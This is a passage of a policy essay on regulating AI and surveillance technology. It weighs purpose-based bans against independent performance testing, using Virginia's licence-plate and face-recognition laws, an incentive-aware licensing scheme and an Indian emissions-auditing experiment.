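Virginia's rules on automatic licence plate readers show how easy it can be to lie about a purpose. Since July 2025 the state has allowed police to search the data only for listed purposes. WHRO (2026), a public broadcaster, analysed 200,000 search logs from nearly 150 agencies, covering July to October 2025. Officers often gave broad or vague reasons for their searches. The journalists could see this by reading the logs, without any technical test. But a vague reason doesn't show whether a search was improper, so someone would have to examine the case behind the search to find out.

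Virginia's own check on license plate readers relies on what agencies report about themselves. Nearly all agencies with readers answered the latest survey, according to *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026). Only six reported having no policy, down from 26 a year earlier, and seven reported keeping data for more than 21 days, down from 33. The agencies may have improved or learned which answers cause trouble. Staff of the state crime commission still couldn't determine whether agencies fully complied.

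To check performance figures, a regulator needs expertise and access to the product, but it doesn't need to know what anyone intended. An independent tester can expose a false score by running new cases, whereas a regulator enforcing a purpose rule has very little evidence without emails, logs or witnesses.

Purpose rules often have a practical advantage, because a government that extends an old ban to AI can use its existing investigators to enforce it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions, concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. In these fields, older law already forbids the conduct and provides a way to enforce the ban. Bans on capabilities have no such predecessor in domestic AI law, and only a handful of the jurisdictions have them. A government that bans a capability first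 has to find people who can measure it.

### Testing inside a closed list

A legislature can combine the two kinds of rule by listing the permitted purposes and requiring a performance test for anyone who claims one of them. A maker with a bad system for a forbidden use then has to lie about both the system's purpose and its performance.

With a loss of 10 and both m and e at 30%, testing alone is worth −1.40 in the model and the ban alone −1.35. If every system that escapes the ban must also take the test, the combination is worth 0.3 × −1.40, or −0.42. This removes more than two-thirds of the harm that remains under either rule alone, even though neither check is any harder to fake.

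That gain depends on the test catching systems that are bad at their real use. A test for scheduling interviews would not stop a system that secretly ranks applicants. A list of permitted purposes makes a good test easier to design, because the tester knows what the system is supposed to do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing a general model apart from its uses can't adequately reveal harms that appear only when someone combines the model with a particular application.

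Virginia tried this combination for police face recognition. In 2021 it banned most police agencies from using the technology, and a year later it allowed them to use it in certain circumstances, according to AP's *Virginia lifts ban on police facial recognition technology* (2022). The version for campus police, in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, authorised 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a dead body. An operator who searched for any other reason committed a misdemeanour, and a second violation meant dismissal. Departments had to keep a complete history of every user's searches, so an inspector would have had evidence of use.

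The performance rule applied to the purposes on the list. An algorithm had to score at least 98% true positives in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and perform about equally well across race, skin tone and sex. Neither the police nor the vendor marked the test. The state's purchasing division decided which algorithms qualified, according to the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025).

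The test was still easier to pass than it looks. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* points out that the algorithm needed 98% true positives on only one relevant dataset. A vendor with several results could therefore rely on its best. The true positive rate also doesn't measure false matches, and the law set no limit on them. If an algorithm wrongly matched one face in 10,000, a search of a million photographs would produce about 100 wrong people. The law partly made up for this by forbidding police to use a match as grounds for a warrant.

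### Making the applicant prove its case

A regulator can also refuse permission until a company supplies convincing evidence. Missing evidence then counts against the company, so it has no reason to lose or withhold any. This works well against companies that hide bad results, but it doesn't by itself stop them from inventing good ones.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how a regulator could discourage providers with bad systems from applying. In its scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence that caps its earnings according to its test results. If the regulator sets the fee and the cap correctly, a provider that knows its system is bad expects to lose money and stays out.

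Suppose the fee is 100 and a provider that passes the test can earn 150. With the test from the model, the provider of a good system has a 90% chance of passing and expects to earn 135, so it applies. The provider of a bad system has a 10% chance and expects 15, so it doesn't. Even if that provider could fake a pass with probability m whenever it would otherwise fail, it would expect a loss unless m exceeded about 63%. The fee therefore deters some cheats the test would miss. It may also deter an honest small company that could earn only 90 from its product.

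The paper proves that such a scheme can work perfectly only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a rule requires the honesty program to be right at least 75% of the time for men and for women. One version scores 95% for men and 65% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each applicant to one version at random scores 80% for both groups and passes, without improving either version. The regulator could treat every such mixture as a failure, but it would also have to refuse an honest provider whose single program scores 80% for both. Rules that set a separate minimum for each group or task often have this problem.

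The theory assumes that the test results are genuine and that providers know how good their systems are. It therefore requires a tester whom the applicant can't influence.

### Testers whom the company doesn't choose

The best evidence on such testers comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their emissions audited and chose and paid the auditors themselves. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%.

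About 88% of the plants over the limit must therefore have received a clean report. If m were that high in the model, testing would be worth −0.44 with a loss of 2, and a ban would be better than testing unless about 89% of systems escaped it.

For two years, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for some of the plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. If m fell by the same proportion, to about 18%, testing would be worth 0.19 in the model, more than any ban can achieve.

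New York's bias audits suggest that this remedy is weaker for AI. The Gujarat technicians could repeat a measurement with a meter and find out who was lying, but a second auditor of hiring software may get a different ratio simply because the law leaves the choice of data open.

### Bans and permissions with a review date

A legislature unsure about a technology's accuracy can set a date on which its rule ends. Virginia's 2022 permission for face recognition, for example, was due to expire on 1 July 2026. Before then, a state department had to report on how police had used the technology and how its accuracy differed between demographic groups.

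The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services had no data to analyse for its report *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), because no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. It then surveyed 199 departments and received 154 usable answers. Three departments said they had used face recognition. Two of them had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and one hadn't known that it had to report. Most of the others hadn't used it because they lacked the money or staff, or had never considered it. The report made no recommendations about accuracy.

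The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the permission among the expiring laws. After it expired, the 2021 text applied again to campus police, who may buy or use the technology only if a statute expressly authorises it.

Setting a review date did not produce evidence, but the legislature had decided in advance that the ban would return without it. Police who want the technology must now persuade lawmakers to allow it. A ban that lapsed on a set date would instead require its supporters to provide evidence or win the votes to keep it.

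A review date would suit a ban imposed because AI systems are too inaccurate. It would give companies a reason to pay for research, but also to exaggerate their results as the date approached, so the legislature should name the tester and the required score when it passes the ban.
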